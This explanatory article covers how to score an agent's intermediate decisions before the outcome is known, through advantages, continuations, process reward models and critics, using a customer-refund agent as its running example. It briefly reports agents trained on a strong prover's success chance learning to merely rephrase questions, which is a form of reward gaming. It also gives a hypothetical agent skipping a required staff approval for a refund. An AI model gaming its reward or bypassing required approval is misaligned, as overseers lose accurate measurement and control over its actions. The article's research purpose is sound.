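# Evaluating a learned agent's intermediate decisions before the final outcome is known

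## What it means to judge a decision before its outcome

A learned agent is a program that chooses its actions using a rule it acquired in training rather than one a programmer wrote. Examples include programs trained to play chess or Go, systems that recommend drug doses, and language models that query databases, run code and send messages for a user. During a task, the agent makes many decisions, or steps, each of which may be a move, a dose, a tool call or a single line of reasoning. A run is the full sequence of steps, including what the agent observes between them. The outcome is the final result by which people judge the run, such as a win, a recovery or a correctly paid refund.

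Most evaluation counts outcomes once they are known, a method that is hard to dispute where it works. Evaluating intermediate decisions means giving each step its own number or label, called a step score. People do this mainly when outcomes come late, depend mostly on luck, or cannot be observed.

Language models that use tools routinely make many decisions before the outcome is known. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how such models learn from delayed results, gives a range of 10 to more than 100 turns per run and cites one setup on a software-repair benchmark where agents averaged about 64. A single result at the end of such a run gives very little information about whether the decision at turn 3 was good. If a training method applies the result of a failed run equally to every turn, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of sound calls after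 it.

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, start with a lottery. Two people each buy a ticket and pick their favourite numbers, and one of them wins a million dollars. The winner's choice did lead to the prize, but both choices had the same expected payoff, so the prize is no evidence that the winner chose better. This is easy to see with one decision and one random draw, but much harder with fifty of each. Credit assignment is the task of dividing responsibility for an outcome among the steps that led to it. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) treat telling lucky successes from earned ones as a central difficulty wherever feedback is delayed and noisy.

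Sometimes the outcome is never observed. A patient moves away before the follow-up visit, or a user closes the window without saying whether the advice worked. This is the most difficult case because the step scores can't be checked against outcomes and need some other support. If outcomes are only late or noisy, an evaluator can eventually collect enough of them to check the scores.

### States, policies and values

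The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. A state, written s, is everything about the situation that affects what can happen next. In chess, that is more or less the position on the board. For a language model writing an answer, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far. For an agent that uses tools, the state also includes databases and web pages that the agent sees only in part. The policy, written π, gives a probability to every step a that the agent could take in each state. For a language model, the policy is the model itself.

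A reward is a number assigned to an event during the run, and the return, G, is the sum of the rewards from a given point to the end. Many textbooks multiply later rewards by a discount factor for each step of delay. Yang and colleagues note that work on language models commonly sets this factor to 1 because the runs are finite. The formulas below leave it out. In most of this work, the reward is zero until the last step, when it is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The expected return is then the probability of success.

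The value of a state is the expected return if the policy π makes all the remaining choices:

V(s) = E[G | s]

The action value fixes the next step and leaves the rest to π:

Q(s, a) = E[G | s, a]

The advantage is the difference between the two:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V, Q and the advantage all depend on the policy π. A state has a value only under some policy, so a chess position that is winning for a grandmaster may be lost for a beginner. V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the steps the policy might take, weighted by how often it takes them. The advantage therefore compares a step with what this agent usually does in that state, and the advantages average to zero over the agent's own choices.

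Pignatelli and colleagues use a small example to show why both the action value (Q) and the advantage (A) are useful. In a toy maze, the first turn alone decides whether the agent gets the reward. After the correct turn, every later step has an action value of 1, the best possible, and an advantage of 0, because nothing the agent does from there makes any difference. They argue that a step can be optimal without being necessary. The advantage shows this, but the action value does not. However, an advantage of 0 can also mean that the agent already reliably makes the correct choice at a step that matters. If the agent chooses the first turn by coin toss, the correct turn has an advantage of +0.5. If training has taught it to make that turn every time, the same turn has an advantage of 0, although the reward still depends on it.

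The last quantity is the temporal-difference error, which compares the value of one state with the value of the next:

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward at this step and s′ is the next state. When rewards come only at the end, δ is the change in the chance of success from one state to the next, with the outcome used as the final value.

### A refund that nearly failed

Suppose a shop uses a language model to handle support requests, and a customer reports broken headphones. The run succeeds if the customer receives the right amount of money. The probabilities below are invented, but we treat them as exact for now.

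| Step | What the agent does | Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the order; the query works | 0.60 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| 2 | Tells the customer, wrongly, that the return period is over | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| 3 | Rereads the shop's terms and corrects itself | 0.25 | 0.65 | +0.40 |
| 4 | Issues the refund, which goes through | 0.65 | 1 | +0.35 |

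The second of the four steps was a bad mistake that nearly made the run fail, but anyone who looked only at the outcome would count all four as successes.

The four changes add up to +0.40, which is the outcome minus the starting value, 1 − 0.60. This is no accident of the numbers. Written out, the sum is

(0.75 − 0.60) + (0.25 − 0.75) + (0.65 − 0.25) + (1 − 0.65)

and every value except the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, uses the same rearrangement: the error of any prediction, meaning the gap between it and the eventual outcome, equals the sum of all the later changes in prediction. The identity is useful because it turns one verdict on a run into a set of contributions that account for all of it, with nothing left over. (Potential-based shaping, a way of adding intermediate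 rewards in training without changing which policy is best, relies on the same cancellation.)

The step scores add up to the right total whatever the middle values are, so a correct total is no evidence that any single score is right. If the three middle values were 0.10, 0.90 and 0.20, the changes would be −0.50, +0.80, −0.70 and +0.80. These would still add up to 0.40, but the wrong message to the customer would tie for the highest score. The values themselves have to be accurate, and most of the difficulty of the subject is making them accurate.

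### Skill and luck in one step

Even with exact values, a change in value is not quite a judgement on the agent. Look at step one again. Suppose the order database answers with probability 0.8, which takes the run to 0.75, and times out with probability 0.2, which takes it to 0.50. Before anyone knows which will happen, the action value of the query is

0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.70

so its advantage over the starting value of 0.60 is +0.10. The remaining +0.05 came from the database answering, and the agent had no hand in that.

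The correction is small here because the more likely result occurred. Had the query timed out, the chance of success would have fallen from 0.60 to 0.50, a change of −0.10, and a reader of the table would have rated a sound decision poorly. The decision's advantage would still have been +0.10, and bad luck would have contributed −0.20. The luck averages out over many runs, since 0.8 × 0.05 equals 0.2 × 0.20, but in any single run it may well be larger than the advantage.

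In general, when a step brings no reward of its own, the change in value splits like this:

V(s′) − V(s) = [Q(s, a) − V(s)] + [V(s′) − Q(s, a)]

The first bracket is the advantage and the second is luck. Pan and Schölkopf apply this split to a whole run. They treat the environment's randomness as the moves of an imaginary second player, "nature", which chooses the next state after the agent acts, and they show that the luck term equals nature's advantage. The return of a run is then the value of its starting state plus the agent's advantages and nature's. Subtracting nature's advantages from the return gives a steadier measure of the agent's performance.

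If the environment contains no randomness, the luck term is zero and the change in value equals the advantage. Yang and colleagues point out that this is true of a language model writing text, because the next state is the old text with the new piece added, and all the randomness is in the model's own choices. Step scores are therefore cleaner for pure reasoning, and luck comes back in with the first tool call. When a model hits on the right idea by a fortunate random draw, the whole gain counts as skill, because the draw was part of its own policy and the luck term covers only randomness in the environment. I doubt that everyone would use the word "skill" that way.

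The split is hard to compute in practice because a log records only one branch. The log of the refund run shows a query that worked, but not the 0.2 and 0.50 for the time-out. Pan and Schölkopf note that the transition probabilities are usually unknown and that there are usually too many possible next states to sum over, so they train a second model to approximate the environment's random transitions. Methods without such a model use δ despite its noise. The missing branches hardly matter for the wrong message at step two, which needed no random event to do harm. If the chance of success would have fallen to 0.25 whatever the customer replied, the full −0.50 is attributable to the agent.

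### From checkers to temporal differences

The idea of scoring a decision by the change in a prediction is almost as old as machine learning. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that a computer could learn to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program, after 8 or 10 hours of machine play. The program could learn before a game ended. According to Sutton, it used the difference between its evaluations of each pair of successive positions to correct the earlier evaluation.

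Two years later Marvin Minsky stated the general problem, in a passage quoted by Pignatelli and colleagues: "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". He imagined a million decisions behind one won game of chess and asked whether each could simply get a millionth of the credit. He thought this would work only where the decisions are nearly independent, and that such systems solve only weak problems. GRPO, a widely used algorithm for training language models, still gives every token of a run the same credit, which is the run's reward minus the average reward of a group of runs from the same prompt. Zhang thinks this works reasonably well for a single piece of reasoning but badly over a hundred turns with tools.

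Sutton supplied the theory, along with a short argument that an estimate made before the outcome can be a better standard for judging a step than the outcome itself. Suppose a player knows from experience that a certain position loses 90% of the time. In the next game, a position the player has never seen before leads straight into the bad one, but the player wins anyway. A method that learns from outcomes pairs the new position with the win and rates it as winning, while a method that learns from successive predictions pairs it with the bad position and rates it as a likely loss. The second rating is better because whatever led to the win happened afterwards and had nothing to do with the new position.

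Sutton gives conditions for this argument. The 90% figure has to be about right, and he says that the example ignores errors in it and does not prove that his methods are better on balance. The argument also fails if the bad position loses except when the player reaches it through the new one. In that case the outcome is the better guide, because the history matters and the description of the state leaves it out. The benefit is also limited to small samples, because both methods should arrive at the same ratings given unlimited experience. In a toy simulation of random walks, with ten walks to learn from, Sutton found that every method he tried that gave extra weight to recent changes in prediction came closer to the true probabilities than learning from outcomes alone.

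Those conditions matter in practice for a tool-using agent. Its runs use a lot of resources, which favours estimates made during the run, but much of its state is hidden, which makes those estimates prone to error.

### Four things a step score can mean

So far, a good step has meant one that raises this agent's expected outcome. People who score steps often use a different standard. They may ask whether the step is correct in itself, as a valid inference or a true statement is, or whether it raises the chance of success if this agent continues, or if a better agent does. They may also ask whether the step complies with a rule or whether the agent's overseer would approve of it.

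The same step can get a different answer to each of these questions. In another order from the same shop, the customer paid €40 with a gift card and €60 with a bank card. The agent begins a split refund, sending each amount back to the card it came from. The amounts and destinations are right. But when two transactions are open in the payment tool, this agent often sends one of them twice, so beginning the split refund lowers its chance of success from 0.65 to 0.40. If a stronger model without this problem were to finish the task, the same step would raise the chance of success from 0.80 to 0.95. The shop also requires a member of staff to approve any refund to more than one account, and the agent did not ask for approval.

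| Meaning of the score | Verdict on the split refund | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in itself | Good | Knowledge of the facts and of the domain |
| Raises this agent's chance of success | Bad, −0.25 | An estimate of how this agent carries on |
| Raises a better agent's chance of success | Good, +0.15 | A better agent, or a model of one |
| Complies with the rule | Bad | The rule, or the overseer's judgement |

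All of these verdicts are correct, and which one to use depends on what the score is for. Someone deciding whether to let this agent continue needs the agent's own chance of success, and can check an estimate of it by running the agent from that point many times and counting the successes. But that chance can change when the agent does. If the agent is retrained to handle two transactions, the −0.25 is out of date, even though the step is the same. The score also drops very little for errors the agent usually catches, such as an arithmetic slip that a model nearly always notices two lines later.

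Correctness doesn't depend on which agent takes the later steps. A competent person can check whether a line of algebra is valid without knowing the final outcome. But correct steps don't always make progress. An agent handling a refund could accurately restate the customer's request in every message and never get closer to issuing the refund. Many steps also can't be true or false. It is hard to say what would make a web search correct, other than its turning out to be useful.

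The literature does not always distinguish these two meanings. One well-known way of labelling steps in mathematical solutions, as Zhang describes it, samples several continuations from a step and labels the step "correct" if enough of them reach the right answer. This measures one model's chance of success from that step. Yang and colleagues compare this method with the older practice of paying people to judge each line, and cite work which found that labels from continuations are often worse than human ones. Some of that gap may be plain error, but I suspect some of it exists because the two procedures measure different things, and sampling more continuations would not remove that part.

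Scoring a step by how well a better agent would do after it matters most in training, where a step that the agent cannot yet exploit may be the one worth learning. Zhang's survey covers one method that defines the reward for a step as its advantage under an optimal policy (optimal for an objective that also rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied). This definition is attractive because it does not shift each time the agent changes, but the reward is hard to measure because nobody has the optimal policy. Using it to advise the present agent can also be harmful. In the refund case, it recommends a step that this agent will probably mishandle.

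Approval is the meaning that still applies when no outcomes are available. Yang and colleagues describe reward models trained on people's preferences, checks against written rules, and language models acting as judges, all of which can score a decision even if no one ever learns how the run turned out. Nothing guarantees that these scores track success, however, and they can reproduce an overseer's misconceptions. But approval can also cover requirements that the chance of success leaves out. If the shop wants a member of staff to see every split refund, then sending one to the customer unseen is a breach even if the refund succeeds, and a score based only on success won't detect it.

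Even after the meaning is settled, the evaluator must choose what to compare the step with. The query at step one has an action value of 0.70. If the agent skips the query half the time and answers from memory, with an action value of 0.50, the query scores +0.10 against the agent's average behaviour and +0.20 against answering from memory. Zhang defines the credit of a step generally as the expected difference in reward between taking it and taking a declared alternative from the same state, with the same procedure followed afterwards. The advantage is the special case in which the alternative comes from the agent's own policy. Changing the alternative, the policy that continues the run, the point at which the run stops or the test of success changes the quantity being measured, so Zhang asks anyone who reports a step score to declare all four.

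## Estimating a decision's value by continuing the run many times

An evaluator can measure an agent's chance of success from a given point in a run by putting the agent back there many times and counting how often it succeeds. This is a Monte Carlo estimate, which uses the average of random samples in place of an expectation that nobody can calculate exactly. Each fresh completion of the run is a continuation, which the literature also calls a rollout. To score a single step, the evaluator does the following:

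1. Restore the state just before the step and let the agent finish the run K times.
2. Restore the state just after the step and let the agent finish K more times.
3. Average the outcomes in each group and subtract the "before" average from the "after" average.

If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, each average is the fraction of continuations that succeed. In the second step of the refund run, the agent wrongly tells the customer that the return period is over. If 150 of 200 continuations succeed from the state before the message and 50 of 200 succeed from the state after it, the step scores 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.50.

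When the environment is random, the evaluator has to decide whether "after the step" means before or after the environment responds. For the order query in the first step of the same run, continuations that start after the database has answered give +0.15, which includes the luck of getting an answer. To get the advantage of +0.10, the evaluator goes back to the state before the query, makes the agent send it, and lets the database answer or time out afresh in every continuation. These continuations can produce the outcomes missing from the log, so the evaluator does not need the second model that Pan and Schölkopf train for this purpose.

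### How many continuations it takes

If the true chance of success from a state is p, the fraction of successes among K independent continuations has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of

√(p(1 − p) / K)

When the true chance of success from a state is 50%, the standard error of the estimate is 0.17 with 9 continuations and 0.03 with 256. With 9 continuations, the estimate can easily come out at 33% or 67%.

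A step score is the difference between two such estimates, so its variance is the sum of theirs. If p is about the same for both, the standard error of the score is √(2p(1 − p) / K). At p = 0.5, a change of 0.10 equals two standard errors when K is 200 for each estimate. An evaluator that uses two standard errors as its threshold will still miss a true change of 0.10 about half the time, because the estimated change is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. Detecting such a change four times out of five takes about 390 continuations for each estimate.

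Scoring every step of a 50-step run takes 50 groups of 200 continuations, or 10,000 in total. Neighbouring steps share a group, because the state after one step is the state before the next, and the final state needs none, because its outcome is known. Continuations from later states are shorter, but all 10,000 together come to about 255,000 steps, equivalent to 5,100 runs of the original length. If the original run cost 10 cents, scoring all its steps would cost about $510. Removing the luck from every score would roughly double that cost, because neighbouring steps could no longer share groups.

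Scoring 50 steps also produces false alarms, because two or three scores would exceed two standard errors by chance even if no step made any difference. The errors in consecutive scores are also related, because both scores use the estimate for the state between the two steps. When that estimate is too high, the step leading into the state looks too good and the step after it looks too bad. A gain of 0.08 followed immediately by a loss of 0.08 may therefore come from one bad estimate.

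Fewer continuations are needed where the agent nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. At p = 0.95, detecting a change of 0.10 at two standard errors takes about 38 continuations on each side. An evaluator can also run a few continuations from every step, then run most of the continuations from the steps that look important. The second round needs fresh continuations because a step may have stood out in the first round by chance.

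### From continuations to training labels

Training data can be much cruder than this. Developers commonly label many steps using a few continuations each, then train a process reward model, which scores the steps of new runs without continuations. Random errors in the labels largely average out over a big training set, but systematic errors do not. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) found in *Rewarding Progress* that with a small sampling budget, covering more solutions with fewer continuations per step worked better, and that extra continuations per step helped only when the budget was larger.

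*Math-Shepherd* (Shao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to mathematics. It defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and labelled the steps of about 440,000 solutions using eight continuations per step. People had to supply only the correct final answer to each problem. The model that wrote the continuations, called the completer, could differ from the one that wrote the solution.

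They considered two kinds of label. A soft label is the fraction of continuations that reach the correct answer. A hard label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches it and 0 if none does. With N continuations from a state whose chance of success is p, the hard label is 1 with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

A bad step can therefore easily get the hard label "good". The wrong message in the refund run left the agent with a 0.25 chance of success. With eight continuations, at least one would succeed 90% of the time, so this message, the worst step of the run, would usually get the label "good".

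To check the labels, Shao and colleagues marked 160 steps by hand. With four continuations per step, the hard labels were right 86% of the time, but further continuations made them less accurate. This can happen because a wrong step gets a hard label of 1 if even one continuation recovers from it. If the completer recovers one time in ten, the probability of that is 0.34 with four continuations, 0.57 with eight and 0.97 with 32. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones as the number of continuations grew.

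The step scorer was useful even though its training labels were imperfect. Shao and colleagues had it pick one answer from 256 candidate solutions and compared it with an outcome reward model, which scores a finished solution as a whole. Across three solution-writing models, the step scorer's picks were correct 1.7 to 4.1 percentage points more often on competition problems and 0.7 to 1.4 points more often on grade-school problems.

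*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, a method that needs fewer continuations. It builds on an earlier finding that a process reward model needs labels only up to the first wrong step of a solution. To find that step in a solution with a wrong answer, OmegaPRM runs eight continuations from the midpoint. If any of them succeeds, it treats the first half as sound and searches the second half. If none does, it searches the first half. It repeats this procedure on the remaining part. A solution in 16 pieces takes about four rounds, or 32 continuations, compared with 128 for testing every piece.

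The method also stores the continuations in a tree and searches the failed ones as new solutions. It more often picks wrong answers that began from states with a high success rate, since these contain mistakes the model could have avoided. With the same amount of computation, Luo and colleagues obtained 15 million labels instead of 200,000.

Luo and colleagues report that one model's accuracy on 500 competition problems rose from 51% to 69.4%. Most of that gain came from sampling 64 answers and taking a majority vote, which reached 67.2% without step scores. Weighting the votes by step scores added the other 2.2 points.

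The binary search assumes that a run has a single point before which it can succeed and after which it can't. This assumption suits mathematics better than tool use. An agent with tools may make a mistake, repair it and then fail for an unrelated reason. Its chance of success falls, rises and falls again, and a binary search will find at most one of these falls. It will often miss mistakes that the agent has a reasonable chance of repairing.

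### How the labels compare with human and model judgements

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained process reward models on labels from three sources: hard labels from eight continuations per step, a large language model's judgements of each step, and a public dataset of human judgements. They tested whether the models could find the first wrong step in a solution, or recognise that there was none, and whether they could pick the best of eight answers.

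| Source of the step labels | Training samples | Finding the first error (F1) | Best of eight (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| A language model's judgement | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

F1 here combines how often the model finds the first error in a flawed solution with how often it passes a sound one. The label sources rank in opposite orders on the two tests. But the differences in the last column are small, and a plain majority vote over the eight answers scored 66.2%, better than all three. The comparison with human labels is also loose, because they covered different solutions. Only the first two rows compare labels on the same solutions.

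The gap in finding errors depends heavily on difficulty. On grade-school problems, the model trained on continuations had the best F1 of the three. On olympiad-level problems, it found the first error in only 12% of the flawed solutions and wrongly reported errors in almost half of the sound ones. The model trained on judgements correctly accepted 95% of the sound ones. A likely reason is that the completer often fails on hard problems even from a correct partial solution. If it succeeds one time in ten, all eight continuations from a correct step fail 43% of the time, and the step gets the label "wrong".

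A wrong step can get a high value in several ways. The completer may correct the mistake. The mistake may have no effect on the answer, as when a solution miscalculates a quantity that it never uses. Or the completer may reach the right answer by bad reasoning, which is easy when there are few possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, a guess is right half the time, whatever steps came before it. Zhang and colleagues checked solutions with correct answers by hand and found that a substantial share contained wrong steps, with a larger share on harder problems. Such solutions also explain the reversal in the table, because the best-of-eight test checks only the final answer and so penalises a scorer for marking them down.

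Running more continuations will not fix this, because it brings the estimate closer to the completer's true chance of success, which can be high even after a wrong step. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method tries to judge whether a step is correct now from what might happen later, and that a model trained on such labels is actually a value model. Their finding supports distinguishing whether a step is correct from whether it is likely to lead to success.

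Continuations are still useful when combined with a judging model. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the continuations and the judging model agreed on the location of the first error. This left about 40% of the data, and a model trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. The 7-billion-parameter model they released, trained on labels filtered this way, had an F1 of 73.5, compared with 56.5 for a model of the same size trained on human labels.

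Researchers disagree about whether hard or soft labels work better. Shao and colleagues found that the choice made no substantial difference to the trained scorer. Luo and colleagues found that soft labels gave 70.1% accuracy on a small set of steps, compared with 63.3% for hard labels. Zhang and colleagues found little difference before filtering and a clear advantage for hard labels afterwards. They argue that soft labels give many entirely correct steps scores well below 1, which makes them harder to distinguish from incorrect steps. That argument applies when the aim is to detect errors. An evaluator who wants to know the chance of success should prefer the soft label because it estimates that chance.

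The main complaints about labelling by continuation are still that the labels are noisy and take a lot of computation to produce. *SCAN* (2025) identifies these as the method's two key challenges, and the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that the labels remain tied to the final answer. Such labels are still in use. For example, *StepWiser* (2025) uses labels derived from verified final answers to train a model that judges reasoning steps.

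### Choosing who continues the run

Setlur and colleagues disagree with Zhang and colleagues about what the labels are for. Setlur's group wants an agent that gets more final answers right. They argue that a step's score should therefore measure progress, meaning the change in the chance of success, rather than the step's correctness, because a model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on its way to a solution.

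They illustrate this with beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps only the most promising. Suppose one candidate step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a strong position, and another raises it by 0.20 from a weaker one. A search that ranks candidates by the chance of success after each step may keep the harmful step and drop the helpful one, because most of the harmful step's score came from its starting position. Adding the change in the chance of success to the ranking corrects for this.

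The change still depends on which policy continues the run. Setlur and colleagues call this policy the prover and argue that it should usually differ from the agent. If the agent rarely succeeds from anywhere, nearly all of its own continuations fail and every step scores about zero. Every step also scores about zero with a very strong prover, because it succeeds from almost anywhere, even after a useless step. Setlur and colleagues also found that rewarding agents in training with a strong prover's chance of success, rather than with the change in that chance, produced agents that only rephrased the question. The prover could still solve the problem after each rephrasing, so the rephrasing earned a high reward.

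We can build a convenient family of provers by giving the agent K attempts and counting a success if any attempt is correct. If the agent's own chance of success is p, the prover's is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For example, the agent might succeed 30% of the time after a good step and 10% after a bad one.

| Prover | After the good step | After the bad step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
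| Best of 4 attempts | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Best of 32 attempts | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

This is the same formula as for the hard label, because a hard label from eight continuations is in effect one trial of a best-of-eight prover with a perfect answer checker. The formula always increases with p, so a best-of-K prover ranks two steps from the same state in the same order as the agent does, and only a different model can change that order. Best-of-K sampling changes only the gap between the two steps' success rates.

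Setlur and colleagues also require that the prover's scores for steps not differ too much from the agent's own, since the prover would then favor steps that the agent cannot use. Within those limits, the prover can be weaker than the agent. In experiments with models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on competition mathematics, the best prover for the 27-billion model was the 9-billion one. Among best-of-K provers for the smallest model, K = 4 worked better than 2 or 32. With models trained to predict a prover's advantages, beam search was more than 8% more accurate than choosing among finished solutions with an outcome reward model. Using the same scores as rewards in training gave accuracy more than 7% higher than outcome rewards alone. These results all come from mathematics problems with answers that a program can check, and a prover can be useful for training or search even if its scores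 don't describe the agent accurately.

An evaluator deciding whether this agent should carry on still needs the agent's own continuations. A second set, run with a stronger model, helps to decide when to hand the task over, because the gain from handing over is the difference between the two models' chances of success. In the split-refund example, before the agent began the split refund, its chance of success was 0.65 and the stronger model's was 0.80, so handing over would have raised the chance of success by 0.15. After that step, the agent's chance was 0.40 and the stronger model's was 0.95, so handing over would have raised it by 0.55.

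### Restoring the state

All of these methods assume that a continuation starts from the state the run was in. For pure text this is easy, because the evaluator can give the model the text so far, as *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) does. For an agent with tools, the evaluator also has to restore files, databases, running programs and anything else that can affect what happens next.

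Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested how faithful a restored state is. They wanted to replay runs to find the causes of failure, but their measurements apply to any use of continuations. They saved snapshots at 24 points in a benchmark for tool-using agents and checked that the restored copies were byte-for-byte identical to the originals. A fixed program with the correct solution then continued the run from each point, so that no language model added randomness. The benchmark made tool calls fail at random, and the program retried failed calls.

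The restored runs differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 of 24 when 20% did. The cause was the random number generator, which produces a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting number, or seed. Each tool call used the next part of the sequence, but the snapshot did not include the run's position in it. The restored process therefore had the right seed but started again from the beginning of the sequence, so different tool calls failed. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position as well, all 24 states matched the original run. Rebuilding a state by replaying every earlier action from the same seed also worked.

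Only comparing the restored copies with the original run, or with a run rebuilt from the start, revealed the fault. Five copies of each snapshot matched each other in all 24 states because they all started from the same wrong position. The final result was also always the same, because the program kept retrying until it succeeded.

How much this matters depends on what the evaluator is estimating. Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish exact replay, in which the same events happen again, from equality of distribution, in which events have the same probabilities. An average over many continuations needs only equality of distribution, so a different tool call can fail this time as long as calls fail with the same probability. The restored runs diverged about as often as they would have with unrelated random numbers.

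Agreement among the copies is the greater danger when estimating an average. If 200 continuations all start from the same position in the same random sequence, they share much of their luck with the tools, so they are not independent and the standard error is larger than the formula gives, possibly much larger. Each continuation should get its own seed. When an evaluator compares two different steps from the same state, however, using the same set of seeds for both helps, because luck that affects both sides equally cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. This benefit shrinks once the two sides make different numbers of tool calls, because matching calls then no longer draw the same random numbers.

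Some faults do bias an average. In a second benchmark, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that the program ignored restored database files and kept using copies in its memory, without reporting an error. With that fault, a continuation could start from the state the previous one left behind. To check for such problems, the evaluator can save a snapshot halfway through each of a few hundred ordinary runs, let the originals finish, and then complete each run once more from its snapshot. The two success rates should agree to within their standard errors.

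Exact replay may not be possible when another company hosts the model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with identical seeds to one hosted model, and the answers differed in all four pairs they could compare. On a system they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched. Four pairs is a tiny sample, but anyone who needs exact replay from a hosted model should test whether it works first.

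### Actions that cannot be repeated

Sometimes nobody can restore the state. In the refund run, the customer would remember earlier continuations, so later ones would not start from the same state. Running 200 real continuations from the wrong message would also send the customer at least 200 more messages, and about 50 of the continuations would end in a refund.

The evaluator can instead run the continuations in a copy of the shop, with a duplicate database, a payment service that moves no money and a language model playing the customer. The copy must have no connection to the real payment or message systems. The scores then measure the agent's chances in the copy. If the simulated customer is more patient than real ones, the wrong message will look less harmful than it was. The evaluator can detect a large error of this kind by comparing success rates in the copy with those of real runs,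 but should include runs in which something went wrong, because the customer's patience matters most there.

The evaluator can also stop each continuation just before the irreversible action and judge the action itself. For example, a person or a program can check whether a pending refund has the right amount and account without moving any money. This works when the action has predictable consequences. It also lets the evaluator score a step before the agent takes it for real, when the agent can still choose a different one.

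The consequences of a drug dose are not predictable in this sense, and there is no reliable copy of the patient. If doctors do not know which of two doses is better and patients consent, a trial can assign the doses at random and compare the results. Each patient provides one outcome, so the trial estimates the average effect of the decision on patients of that kind, but it can't show what the other dose would have done for any one of them. The sample sizes from earlier still apply, with patients in place of continuations, so detecting a difference of 0.10 in the chance of recovery at two standard errors takes about 200 people on each dose.

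## Learning step values from finished runs

Continuations take a lot of resources and are sometimes impossible, but many agents have already finished thousands of runs with known outcomes. A critic is a network that learns from such runs to predict the value of a state, usually while the policy is still in training. To score a step in a new run, the evaluator subtracts the critic's prediction for the state before the step from its prediction for the state after it. This method needs no continuations and doesn't change the environment.

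Kazemnejad and colleagues measured how much time a critic saves during training. For a model with 7 billion parameters, each training step took 312 seconds with a critic and 583 seconds with continuations, compared with 80 and 380 seconds for a model with 1.1 billion. Their method used only nine continuations per state by default, far fewer than an evaluator needs to judge a single step.

### Regression on outcomes

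The simplest way to train a critic is to label every state in a run with the run's outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training then adjusts the network to minimize the average squared difference between its predictions and these labels.

This looks crude, because the state after the wrong message in the refund run gets a 1. It works because other runs pass through similar states and fail. For a given state s, the expected squared error is

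E[(V(s) − G)² | s]

The derivative of the expected squared error with respect to the prediction V(s) is 2(V(s) − E[G | s]), which is zero when V(s) = E[G | s]. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is the definition of value. If 100 runs reach the state after the wrong message and 25 of them succeed, the prediction with the smallest squared error is 0.25, even though every label is 0 or 1.

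A language model almost never reaches the same text twice, so its critic has to generalise from similar states. Developers usually start the critic as a copy of the policy, so that it begins with what the policy learned about language and mathematics, and replace the part that outputs the next word with one that outputs a number. The critic's predictions describe the policy that produced the runs, and the correct values change with every update to that policy. All the states in a run share one label, so a thousand states from one run contain far less information than a thousand separate outcomes.

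In *AutoPSV*, Lu, Dou and colleagues (2024) labelled steps using a model trained by regression on the outcomes of finished solutions to mathematics problems. They marked a step as wrong if the predicted chance of success fell by more than a set fraction. If that fraction is one half, the wrong message in the refund run counts as an error, because the chance of success falls by two thirds, from 0.75 to 0.25. A fall from 0.75 to 0.40 doesn't count because it is less than half.

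Lu and colleagues tested the method on calculation errors, meaning equations whose two sides don't match. With a threshold of 50%, its recall (the share of errors it found) was 0.90 and its precision (the share of its alarms that were real errors) was 0.85. With a threshold of 90%, recall fell to 0.80 and precision rose to 0.94. These are good results, but a calculator can find the same errors, so they are weak evidence that the method can find subtler mistakes.

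### Bootstrapping and the bias-variance trade-off

Outcomes are noisy labels. In the state after the wrong message, the label is 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so its standard deviation is 0.43. Bootstrapping replaces the outcome with the critic's estimate for the next state, so the training target for V(s) becomes r + V(s′). With this target, Sutton's player still learns that the new position is probably bad, even after a lucky win.

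The bootstrapped target usually has lower variance than the outcome label, because a good estimate for the next state already averages over what might happen later. But if that estimate is wrong, the error spreads to the states before it, so bootstrapped targets have some bias, unlike outcome labels.

The same choice comes up when an evaluator turns a critic's values into step scores. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) controls it with a number λ between 0 and 1. If δₜ is the temporal-difference error at step t, the score of that step is

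Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

When λ is 0, only the immediate change in value counts. When λ is 1, the intermediate values cancel and the score is G − V(sₜ), the rest of the run's return minus the value before the step. The four steps of the refund run get these scores:

| Step | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Looks up the order | +0.15 | +0.04 | +0.34 | +0.40 |
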